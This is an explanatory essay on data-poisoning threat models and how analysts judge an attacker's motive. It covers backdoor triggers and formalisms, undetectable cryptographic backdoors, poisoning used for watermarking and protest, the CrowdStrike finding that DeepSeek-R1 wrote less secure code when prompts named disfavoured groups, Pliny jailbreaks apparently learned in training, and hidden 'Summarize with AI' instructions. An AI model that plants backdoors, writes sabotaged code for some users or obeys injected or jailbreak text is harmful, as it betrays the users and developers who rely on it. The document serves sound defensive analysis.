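# Data poisoning threat models and the role of attacker motive in risk assessment

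## Poisoned training data and the parts of a threat model

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data to change how the trained model behaves. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed two years later. Large language models have given attackers more opportunity, because developers train them partly on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

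Criminals, protesters and graduate students can all poison training data, and their poisoned files may look alike. Words like "goal" and "intent" have several meanings in ordinary language, which makes it hard to discuss how much a security analyst should care about who wrote the files and why they did it.

### How altered examples change a model

A model learns from examples, each of which pairs an input with the right output. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the right output is the text that comes next. A training algorithm then searches for the version of the model that makes the smallest total error. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the search like this:

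f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here F is the set of models the algorithm can choose from, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and correct output of example i, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from yᵢ. Every example adds one term to the sum, whoever wrote it. Someone who can add examples can therefore add terms, which shifts the best-fitting model toward fitting those examples.

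A poisoned example can look harmless. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who wants to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" past a filter that only counts words. The spammer first sends a harmless message with the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter retrains on that message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the advertisement through.

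Poison can also degrade a model's overall performance. Attackers have sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate email, so that the retrained filter started blocking legitimate email too. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that developers can usually detect it because standard measures such as accuracy drop sharply. In the simplest version, the attacker only mislabels examples, but may have to mislabel a large percentage of the training set.

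Barreno and colleagues calculated how much clean data limits this kind of attack on one very simple detector, which accepts anything within a fixed radius of the average of its past data. To make it accept a particular point outside that radius, an attacker plants points at the edge, round after round, to move the average towards the target. If the attacker controls all the new data and the detector starts with N clean points, moving the centre by D radii takes at least N × (e^D − 1) planted points. With 1,000 clean points, a shift of one radius takes at least about 1,700 planted points, and a shift of two takes at least about 6,400.

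A backdoor mostly avoids competing with clean data. It is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. What the model then does is called the payload. NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu and colleagues, who in 2017 added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned any image with the patch to it, whatever else the image showed. Ordinary images don't contain the patch, so little clean data contradicts the association, and an accuracy test on ordinary images gives little sign that anything is wrong. An attacker can also change the model's answers on a few chosen inputs without using a trigger, which NIST calls targeted poisoning.

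### A test case, and what does not count as poisoning

In a hypothetical example, an analyst reviews a company's training data for a coding assistant. The analyst finds examples in which a request contains a rare string of characters and the answer is working code that lacks a security check, such as whether a user has permission to open a file. Similar requests without the string are answered with sound code. A model trained on enough of these examples may learn a backdoor, with the string as the trigger and the insecure code as the payload.

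Suppose instead that the company trained the assistant on clean data, but while answering a question, the assistant looks up a web page that contains a hidden instruction to leave out the permission check. The user gets the same bad code, but this is indirect prompt injection, an attack through material that a model reads after training. NIST indexes it separately from data poisoning. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, also separates the two, and divides an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment. The distinction matters most for repair. Removing the page from the model's input also removes the injected instruction, but deleting a poisoned page after training doesn't fix the model, because training on it has already changed the model's parameters.

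Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify attacks differently. They group poisoning with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, because both use data to attack a model. The line between training and use is also not sharp. A backdoor does nothing until somebody puts the trigger into an input, which is why NIST describes backdoor attacks as needing control of data both during training and afterwards. Some companies also keep fine-tuning a model on data from its daily use, as Kiribuchi and colleagues assume in their description of a typical system, so a page that the assistant reads could become training data within days.

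### Threat, vulnerability, likelihood, impact, risk

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), the usual reference for the vocabulary of risk, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. In the test case, the threat is the arrival of the bad examples in the training set. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit, such as a data pipeline that takes in public code without recording where it came from. Impact is the size of the harm. Risk is a function of impact and likelihood, and the guide lets each organisation choose the formula.

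Likelihood combines the chance that the event happens within a stated period and the chance that it leads to harm once it has happened. In the test case, the first is the chance that someone will publish such examples. The second is the chance that the examples will survive the company's filters, the model will learn from them, and the insecure code will end up in software that people use.

The guide also separates an event from its source. In one of its examples, a server goes offline, which could result from a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. The evidence an assessor uses to estimate likelihood depends on the source. For hostile sources, NIST uses the adversary's intent, capability and targeting (how specifically the adversary aims at one organisation, model or group of users). For other sources, it uses historical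 records and similar data. An assessor therefore needs some view of where poisoned examples might come from before choosing what evidence to use.

### Objective, intent, motive and capability

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who might attack, what they want to achieve, what they know and what they can do. "What they want" covers at least two questions, and it helps to have a separate term for each.

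The objective is the technical effect, in this case that the assistant omits the permission check when the string appears. Intent is whether the author meant to cause that effect. Motive is why the author wanted it, for example money, protest, espionage or research. Capability is the author's skill, resources and access. These vary independently. A thief and a spy can have the same objective but different motives. Two protesters with the same grievance can choose different objectives, one planting a backdoor and the other trying to make the assistant worse at everything. An engineer who loads the wrong batch of files by mistake has the capability to poison the data but doesn't intend to.

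Security documents define these terms differently. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, merges objective with motive by using "intent" to cover the effects an attacker wants on computers and data, goals outside the computer such as financial gain, and the risks the attacker will trade off. NIST treats intent as something an assessor can rate, in effect how strongly an adversary pursues its aims. This is different from whether an act was deliberate.

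STIX, a standard format for sharing information about attackers, has separate fields for an attacker's goals, primary motivation, sophistication and resource level. *Identifying a Threat Actor Profile*, a worked example from OASIS, which publishes the standard, describes a fictional gang called Disco Team. Its goal is to steal credit card information, its primary motivation is personal gain, its sophistication is "expert" and its resource level is "organization". Only the actor's name and type are compulsory, so an analyst who doesn't know the motive can leave that field empty, which seems like the right default for poisoning cases.

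In machine-learning papers, "attacker goal" usually means the objective. The usage goes back at least to the 2006 taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, which sorts attacks along three axes:

- Influence: whether the attacker alters the training data ("causative") or only probes the finished model ("exploratory").
- Specificity: whether the attacker cares about particular inputs or any of a broad class.
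- Security violation: whether hostile inputs get through (integrity) or so many errors pile up that the system becomes unusable (availability).

None of these parts of the threat model describes the attacker's motive. In the paper's worked model of the simple detector, the attacker's "goal" is a point G that the attacker wants the detector to misclassify.

The 2010 version comes closer. It defines a threat model as a profile of attackers that covers their motivation and capabilities. Its passage headed "Attacker goal/incentives" gives the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants a filter to block a competitor's sales traffic, but the passage is mostly about which errors the attacker wants. For ease of exposition, Barreno and colleagues also assume that whatever costs the defender benefits the attacker by a similar amount. Under that assumption, the defender's losses already determine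 what the attacker wants, so motive doesn't need separate analysis. They add that their arguments extend to other cost functions, which would be needed for some of the people who might poison data, such as a researcher running a test, who gains nothing when a customer's files leak.

This was a reasonable way to study learning algorithms. Someone designing a sturdier spam filter needs to know which errors an attacker can force, not how the spammer makes money. NIST still sorts attacks on predictive models into availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise under the heading "Attacker Goals and Objectives". A reader from police work or intelligence could easily expect that heading to cover motives, but it lists system properties.

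### Six ways the same examples could get there

The test case could have any of six origins. The details in the table are as invented as the case.

| Origin | Meant to change the model? | Motive | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Yes | To learn whether planted examples survive into a finished model | Technical skill and public posts |
| Protester | Yes | Anger at companies that train on other people's code | Their own public code |
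| Criminal | Yes | Money, from breaking into software that the assistant helped to write | Public posts, perhaps hijacked accounts |
| State service | Yes | Espionage | Skilled staff, money and patience |
| Disgruntled employee | Yes | Revenge | Direct access to the company's data |
| Accident of ordinary data | No | None | None needed |

The accident could happen if a programming course put a rare string in all its exercises as an identifier and left out permission checks to keep the lessons short. Thousands of students might then post their homework online. If the company collected it, the string would appear alongside insecure code throughout the training data.

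The table has no column for the objective because it would be the same in the first five rows. The 2006 taxonomy also classes all five together, as causative attacks on integrity, towards the targeted end. The accident in the sixth row doesn't fit that taxonomy. It isn't strictly poisoning, which is deliberate by definition, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks excludes flaws that arise without an adversary. Risk assessment still has to cover such flaws. Bodeau and colleagues concentrate on adversaries, but they repeat the four types of threat source in NIST's risk guide (adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental) and insist that risk management must consider the non-adversarial ones as well. In practice, the analyst has to keep an accident open as a possibility because the files appear before anyone knows which row they belong to, and a trigger can be provably indistinguishable from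 an ordinary feature of the data.

### What the analyst has to decide

Training sets are far too large for people to read, so an analyst searching for poisoned data must first decide which sources and patterns to focus on. Bodeau and colleagues describe three places to start: the attackers, the systems, or the assets that an attack could damage. An analyst who starts from attackers and has a resentful employee in mind will pull the internal access logs, while one who has criminals in mind may begin with recently created accounts on public code sites. NIST holds that knowing an adversary's intent and targeting helps an organisation narrow down which events to consider. This is useful if the knowledge is right, but a search based on a guess may miss the poisoned data.

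An analyst who finds suspect examples then has to decide how the company should respond. It can delete the examples, retrain the model, warn customers, call the police, or quietly watch for someone using the trigger. Deleting the examples makes sense for any of the six possible origins, but calling the police makes sense for only some of them and requires attribution, which is a judgement, with a stated confidence, about who was responsible.

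The last decision is what to fix first. The company has to divide its money and staff among poisoned data, stolen passwords, unpatched servers and the other risks on its list. If it ranks those risks by likelihood and impact, and estimates likelihood from what adversaries want and can do, then an assumption about motive can move poisoning up or down the list before anyone has found poisoned data.

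## Why a poisoned example does not reveal its author's aim

Poisoned files show what their author did to the data, but usually not why. The standard formal account of a backdoor attack helps explain this.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, start with a clean training set S and an attacker who may alter up to a fraction α of it (the attack budget, typically around 1%). The attacker picks a subset S_P of at most α|S| examples and leaves the rest, S_C, alone. A trigger function τ then makes the same change to every example in S_P, such as adding a patch to an image and changing its label. The altered examples, P = τ(S_P), replace the originals.

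The attacker wants the resulting model to meet two conditions. Let Perf(A → B) be a model's average performance on the examples in B after training on A, and let S′ be the inputs the attacker cares about.

- Effectiveness: Perf(S_C ∪ P → τ(S′)) is large. Since τ also changes the label, this means that the model gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present.
- Imperceptibility: Perf(S_C ∪ P → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′). Without the trigger, the model does about as well as one trained on clean data.

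In the test case, S_P is a batch of coding examples, and τ inserts the rare string into each request and removes the permission check from each answer. None of these formulas includes motive, so a thief and a researcher who pick the same examples and the same τ produce identical files.

### Hats and tennis balls

It can be hard to tell whether there was an attacker at all. Khaddaj and colleagues generated images of hats and pasted them onto varying numbers of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They left the labels unchanged because the pictures still showed cats. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Someone checking the training set would have found correctly labelled and fairly realistic pictures of cats in hats.

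In their other example, Khaddaj and colleagues left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture is enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they note that most definitions would count this as a backdoor attack. The example is slightly odd, because the altered picture does contain a tennis ball, but a small addition still overrides everything else in the picture, which is what an attacker wants from a trigger. They also cite an earlier finding that deer antlers have the same effect in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The programming course's homework in the test case could create another backdoor of this kind.

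It's easy to overstate what follows. Khaddaj and colleagues don't show that nobody can ever detect a backdoor. They argue that detection is impossible without some assumption about the data or the attack, because otherwise nothing separates a trigger from any other feature. They make this case with examples; their theorems are about a detector of their own. They also go through the existing defences and find that each one relies on an assumption that can fail:

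- Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the model's internal representations. An attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which a hat doesn't.
- One assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data. Attacks that keep the labels correct can violate this.
- Others assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Real datasets often contain rare features that matter.

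The detector in "Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when exactly k training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is g(k + 1) − g(k), the difference that one more example makes. To estimate this, the researchers trained 100,000 small models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10, then removed the 10% of examples with the highest suspicion scores. In one experiment, with 1.5% of the images poisoned, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 20% to 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than two points.

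The assumption failed in an experiment where 5% of the training images were poisoned. With that many, adding more made no difference to the model's output, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller random subsets fixed this.

So detection can work well when the assumption holds, but the detector finds influential features regardless of who put them there. If the course's homework were the strongest feature in the company's data, the detector would flag the homework. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, arguing that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better backdoor, so there is no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead. That seems right for cleaning a dataset, but it doesn't help determine what the author was trying to do.

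### When the trainer plants the backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a different problem, which arises when a company pays someone else to train its model. In its hypothetical example, a bank hires a firm called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. Snoogle delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret backdoor key that lets it change a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

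One way to build this backdoor uses digital signatures. A secret key produces signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Snoogle adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's output. Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one would require forging a signature.

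This version does not hide the check from someone who examines the model's internals. In another construction, Snoogle runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm draws. Even an inspector with all the weights and training data can't efficiently tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

Both results assume that the attacker controls the training, or at least its random numbers, and that the inspector has limited computing power. The signature version also requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the other construction requires certain problems about lattices or hidden structure in random data to be hard. These assumptions are standard in cryptography and theoretical computer science. The bigger restriction is that the proof for a fully visible model covers only networks with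 a single hidden layer of random features, which are much simpler than a coding assistant.

Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning can achieve this kind of undetectability, because statistical defences tend to detect its traces. Their result is a reason to worry about a supplier who trains the model, but it doesn't show that a stranger posting code online can hide an attack perfectly.

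### The same techniques with benign aims

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used a backdoor to prove who owns a model. They gave 100 abstract images random labels and trained a classifier on them together with its normal data. On CIFAR-10, the marked model reproduced all 100 labels, while an unmarked model reproduced 7%, and both scored between 93% and 94% on ordinary test images. If someone copies the model, the owner can query the copy with the 100 images and look for the same wrong answers. Their formal definition requires the model to be right on ordinary inputs and reliably wrong on the trigger set, which roughly correspond to imperceptibility and effectiveness.

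Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature backdoor both as an attack and as an ownership mark. In the attack, a valid signature hidden in an image's pixels made the model replace the right label with a wrong one. For the ownership mark, they connected the same kind of signature check to the network in the same way, and a valid signature produced wrong labels that the owner had chosen in advance. They also adapted the design to authenticate users and to trace which customer had leaked a model.

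These schemes need access to the training process or the finished model, but people who only publish data can leave marks too. Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets so that they could spot copied maps. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried this on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They inserted invented passages into books, trained the model on the books, and tested whether it predicted those passages better than similar ones it hadn't been trained on. Passages of 100 tokens (word fragments), each repeated 1,000 times in a book, gave an AUC of 0.748, which is the chance that the test ranks a planted passage above an unseen one. Guessing would give 0.5. Repeating shorter passages 100 times didn't make them easier to detect. Among the 100-token passages repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable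 text to 0.8 for the least.

These copyright traps are a borderline case of poisoning, since their authors want the model to remember a text, not to treat users differently. A strange string repeated across many files could be a copyright trap as easily as a trigger. A follow-up, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), replaces the exact copies with slightly varied ones, so a search for identical strings would miss most of them. Both papers call the author of the protected text "the attacker".

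Other owners mark whole datasets. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) includes a check that the poison doesn't reduce a model's accuracy, so that legitimate users can still train on the recordings. Someone with good intentions can therefore want the poison to be imperceptible as much as a thief does. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes another method for proving who owns a dataset, which teaches a language model a behaviour that appears nowhere in its training text. An analyst reading that text wouldn't find the behaviour or the reason someone planted it.

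*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is harder to call benign or hostile. It alters images so that they look normal to people but teach an image generator the wrong thing. Even a huge training set contains fairly few images of any one subject (about 0.1% for "dog"), and the poison only has to outweigh those. Fifty optimised images were likely to be enough to make Stable Diffusion XL, a popular generator, draw cows when asked for cars, compared with 500 to 1,000 images that were only mislabelled. The damage also spreads to related subjects, so poisoning "fantasy art" affects "dragon". About 250 separate attacks left the model unable to draw anything meaningful.

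Nightshade needs no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. Anyone who asks the poisoned model for a picture of a car gets a picture of a cow, including people who never copied anyone's art. Shan and colleagues describe Nightshade as an attack and propose it as a defence for artists and companies whose work AI developers take without permission. Both descriptions are accurate and apply to the same image files.

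### Poison that comes with a declaration

Well-meaning people who poison data could perhaps say so. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) propose a way to do this in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, partly because an authorised user might otherwise train on protected data by mistake.

In one example, a company called Alice poisons its dashcam footage before publishing it, so that standard models can't learn from it, and adds a faint watermark. A research lab called Bob registers with Alice, agrees to its terms and receives a key. Bob uses the key to confirm the watermark, then removes the poison with a program from Alice. Chad, who downloads the same files without registering, can't do either and ends up with a useless model.

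An image x is a list of d numbers, and the watermark changes q of them by at most ε each. The key ζ is another list of d numbers. To check an image for the watermark, Bob multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives ζᵀx. Zhu and colleagues prove that if q is large enough, a suitable watermark will, with high probability, push this sum above ¾qε for marked images, while it stays below ¼qε for clean ones.

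A backdoor can still work after the poisoned images are watermarked. Zhu and colleagues added watermarks to CIFAR-10 images that already contained Narcissus, an existing backdoor attack. A watermark covering 1,000 of each image's 3,072 numbers was almost perfectly detectable (an AUC of 0.997), and the trigger still succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% without the watermark. When they instead built the poison and the watermark together and gave each its own part of the image, a very long watermark left too little room for the poison, and the trigger's success rate fell to about 10%.

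A valid watermark is strong evidence that someone with the key prepared the file on purpose, but much weaker evidence that their motives were good. The method works whatever the poison is for, so a criminal could mark a backdoor the same way and give accomplices the key so they could avoid it. Zhu and colleagues suggest a second key to stop outsiders from forging marked files, which would help establish who made the declaration but not whether it is honest.

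In practice, a company that collects public files in bulk has no key, like Chad, so its analyst could examine a poisoned file that was carefully declared and still find no declaration.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A case from 2025 has the same structure as the test case. In January of that year, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-R1 for anyone to download. In November, the US security firm CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

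For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Compared with a person's grades for 85 of the answers, the automatic grader was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

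DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt did not describe the customer, and 27.2% of the time when it described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the two figures give an increase of 43%, or about eight percentage points.

The 27.2% figure is weak evidence by itself. Each description got 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions. The wider pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when descriptions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in China) or Falun Gong (a religious movement banned there). A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained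 on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases, which suggests that training on a model's answers may pass on the problem.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website with several of these subjects in the prompt. The site looked finished, with a sign-up form and an admin panel, but DeepSeek-R1 had left out the code that checks who is logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every repeat of the test produced severe flaws. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

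The model's insecure code could be the result of sabotage or a side effect of other training. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to decide, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It points instead to Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to follow those rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general, which may then have affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of spread, from narrow training to broader bad behaviour, emergent misalignment.

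The small size of the effect also suggests an accident. Someone who plants a backdoor usually wants it to work most of the time, as the Narcissus trigger did, and a rise from 19% to 27% is far weaker than that. This isn't decisive, because a patient saboteur might accept a small effect that is easier to deny. The model's refusals look more deliberate. It declined 45% of requests involving Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the answer, and the researchers were running the downloaded model with no outside filter. But training a model to refuse is different from training it to write bad code, so evidence that the refusals were deliberate is only weak evidence that the bad code was.

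The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) in its public list of AI incidents. The entry, based on an earlier report of the experiment, classes the case as an incident because of the harm the code could do, so the OECD didn't need to settle the question of motive.

### Clues that do say something about purpose

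An analyst could learn more from some clues. A clue's value depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than another. If 80% of criminals and 40% of researchers would leave a certain clue, finding it doubles the odds that a criminal rather than a researcher was responsible. If both groups would leave it equally often, finding it doesn't change the odds, however sinister it looks. The grades below are rough judgements on that basis.

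| Clue | Evidence that someone did it on purpose | Evidence of why |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that anyone could exploit | Weak | Very weak |
| Payload that promotes a named company | Moderate | Weak |
| Payload that sends data to one working server | Strong | Moderate |
| Trigger that only the holder of a secret key can supply | Very strong | Weak |
| Sealed key published in advance and opened later | Very strong | Weak |
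| Readable key published before anyone trains on the data | Very strong | Moderate to strong |
| Key that appears only after the discovery | Weak | Very weak |

A payload that promotes a company could be an accident, because popular products appear throughout ordinary text, or a rival could have planted it to embarrass the company. A server address is better evidence, since somebody has to run the server and receives whatever is sent to it. But a researcher counting how often a backdoor fires might also run one. The DeepSeek case shows why it's risky to infer an aim from who benefits. A side effect of training is the more plausible explanation there, even though it's easy to name a government that might like Uyghur websites to be insecure.

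The choice of payload can also make a benign explanation less likely. An ownership mark needs an unusual output, but almost any will do, and Adi and colleagues used random labels. Leaving out a permission check, as in the test case, does far more damage than a mark requires, so an ownership mark is a less likely explanation. A careless programming course or a researcher studying sabotage remains as likely as before.

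A trigger that requires a valid signature almost rules out an accident, because nobody produces valid signatures by chance. It also suggests that the author wanted to control the effect, not spoil the model for everybody. But a thief and an owner would both want that control, as the two versions built by Ngo and colleagues illustrate. Some cryptographic backdoors don't keep control with the author. In the version that tampers with random numbers, anyone who sees how one input was changed can make the same change to others. Someone who only posts poisoned text would also struggle to create an exclusive trigger, because the model learns a fixed string that anyone who reads the training data can copy, including the analyst who found it.

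How much a published key proves depends on when it appeared and who could read it. In Adi and colleagues' scheme, the owner first publishes a commitment, a sealed version of the trigger set that nobody can read and the owner can't change. Opening it later proves that the owner chose the triggers beforehand. Adi and colleagues insist on this order because otherwise someone could study a finished model and make up a matching key. But a sealed commitment gives no warning and is easy to publish, so a criminal could publish one as an alibi and open it only if caught.

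Unlike a poisoned example, a readable notice posted with the files can hint at the author's aim. The notice shows companies how to filter the poison out, so a criminal who posted one would expose the attack. It is more consistent with a researcher, an owner warning companies off, or a protester who wants attention. The analyst should still check the rest of the files, because someone could declare one trigger and plant another.

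## Who poisons training data, and why

Protesters, artists, security researchers, marketers and governments have all put material online to try to change how AI models behave. Few can show that a model learned anything from it. Some cases are only attempts, in which someone planted material but nobody has shown an effect. In others, the material changed the answers of a product that people were using. Some attacks are still hypotheses, which someone has reason to expect but nobody has found.

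News stories tend to call all of this data poisoning, even when the training data stayed the same and the chatbot just looked up a planted web page while answering.

### Learned or looked up

Outsiders rarely see a company's training data, so they have to judge from a model's behaviour whether it learned a claim or looked it up. Timing is a good clue, because a model learns from a new page only after its developer trains it again, which usually takes months. Another clue is whether the model still repeats the claim without internet access. If someone edits the page and the model's answers change soon afterwards, the model is probably looking the claim up.

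These clues are enough to make sense of a hoax from February 2026. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the journalist Thomas Germain, who spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and two Google products were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes noted that it might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying that the article wasn't satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

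The three products almost certainly looked up Germain's website rather than training on it, despite the title of Schneier's post. A day is far too short for all three to retrain, and their answers changed after an edit to the page. Germain wanted to demonstrate a weakness, so he chose a harmless claim and got permission from the real journalists he named. Someone selling fake medicine could do the same thing with no more effort.

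### Protest and self-defence

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, is open about its motive. Its members regard machine intelligence as a threat to the human species, and Futurism, a technology news site, quotes their wish to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project supplies links for website owners to hide in their pages, so that programs collecting text for AI companies will follow them and download poisoned data. A member told The Register, another news site, that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs.

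Poison Fountain is an attempt to poison training data. Nobody has yet shown that its code reached a finished model, and AI companies may find the code easy to filter out.

The project's motive is public, but its members are anonymous. The Register's source says they work for major US AI companies. If so, they are insiders who chose a method that any outsider could use. An analyst who found the buggy code on an ordinary website might not know the motive either.

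A looser kind of protest takes place on Reddit. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a community that started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. One post claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after a bite from Vice President JD Vance, whose age it gave as 205. For some time afterwards, when people asked about Trump's death, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary gave the same cause and date.

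The posts affected a product people use, but again probably through lookup rather than training, because a search summary draws on search results and the false answer has since disappeared. Reddit has taken no action against the community because it considers the posts obvious satire. The satire is obvious to someone who reads the whole post, but the summary reported the death and left out the 205-year-old vice president, the detail that would have shown readers it was a joke.

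Artists who use Nightshade aim more narrowly to protect their own work. Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University list similar tools for other people in an April 2026 article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished. CoProtector protects open-source code. Not all data poisoning tools come from criminals, since Monash University and the Australian Federal Police created Silverer, which lets people alter their own photos so that nobody can use them to make deepfakes.

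Nightshade damaged image generators in experiments. Nobody has publicly shown that poisoned art made a commercial generator worse, so using these tools outside the laboratory also counts as an attempt.

### Pliny and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim that someone poisoned the training data of a deployed language model concerns DeepSeek-R1. "Pliny the Liberator" is the pseudonym of someone who publishes jailbreaks on GitHub and X. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), in *Poison in the Pipeline*, describe a prompt that asked the model to research what Pliny writes about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. The model dropped its safety rules even though it had no internet connection. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained it on Pliny's GitHub repository, which contained jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

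In July 2024 Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, predicted that poisoned data would take about six months to show up in new models. The DeepSeek result came the following January, which fits his prediction.

If the model really was offline, it couldn't have looked anything up, so this is better evidence than the hot-dog hoax, though not proof. Figueroa and Pliny inferred what was in DeepSeek's data from the model's behaviour, without examining the data. They also don't report sending the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's, which would be an obvious control. If the jailbreak worked just as well with the invented name, the prompt would explain the result and the repository would be irrelevant. The model could also have picked up the general idea from other people's posts about Pliny. Training data still seems the probable source.

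It's less clear whether Pliny meant to poison anything. The repository may exist only to give people jailbreaks to paste into a chatbot. But The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes Pliny on a similar stunt with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. Pliny said this one worked through the model's search tool, which found instructions "I seeded into the internet months ago". It sounds as if Pliny expected models to find the material. The two tricks were very similar and happened within weeks of each other, but they may have worked in different ways.

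Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a third case in a blog post. Typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the safeguards of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Banerjee thinks this happened because xAI had trained Grok on posts from X, where Pliny's jailbreaks were widespread. Grok can also search X while it answers, so lookup is a possible explanation here too. Banerjee calls the effect unintentional and knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories.

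A later report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, is less cautious and describes Pliny as having placed malicious text in public repositories to backdoor DeepSeek-R1. The known facts are consistent with a deliberate attack, but also with Pliny sharing jailbreaks openly and later discovering that a model had learned them. Only a deliberate attack would be data poisoning in the strict sense, though users would get the same unlocked model either way.

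### Marketing

Companies have a commercial motive to influence chatbots because people ask chatbots what to buy. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reports that the moderators of a Reddit community about biohacking, where people discuss supplements and experimental drugs, accused sellers of peptides and hormone therapy of secretly spamming the community so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts. The moderators then banned new posts on both subjects.

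Marketers call this answer engine optimisation, by analogy with search engine optimisation. Reddit is an attractive place to do it because, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), it is one of the sources that chatbots cite most often. Reddit told AdNews that its latest defences had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments and were blocking 23 million views of spam a day, although those figures cover all kinds of spam.

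The moderators' complaint is evidence of attempts, but it doesn't establish how often a chatbot ended up recommending the peptides. Still, the method is plausible. Koebler also quotes researchers who found that 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could get AI agents to produce spam or scams "pretty consistently", although those agents retrieved the text rather than training on it.

Microsoft reported a different method in February 2026. Companies had been hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a visitor clicked one, the visitor's AI assistant received an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This method targets the assistant's stored memory about one user rather than the training data, and deleting the memory should undo it.

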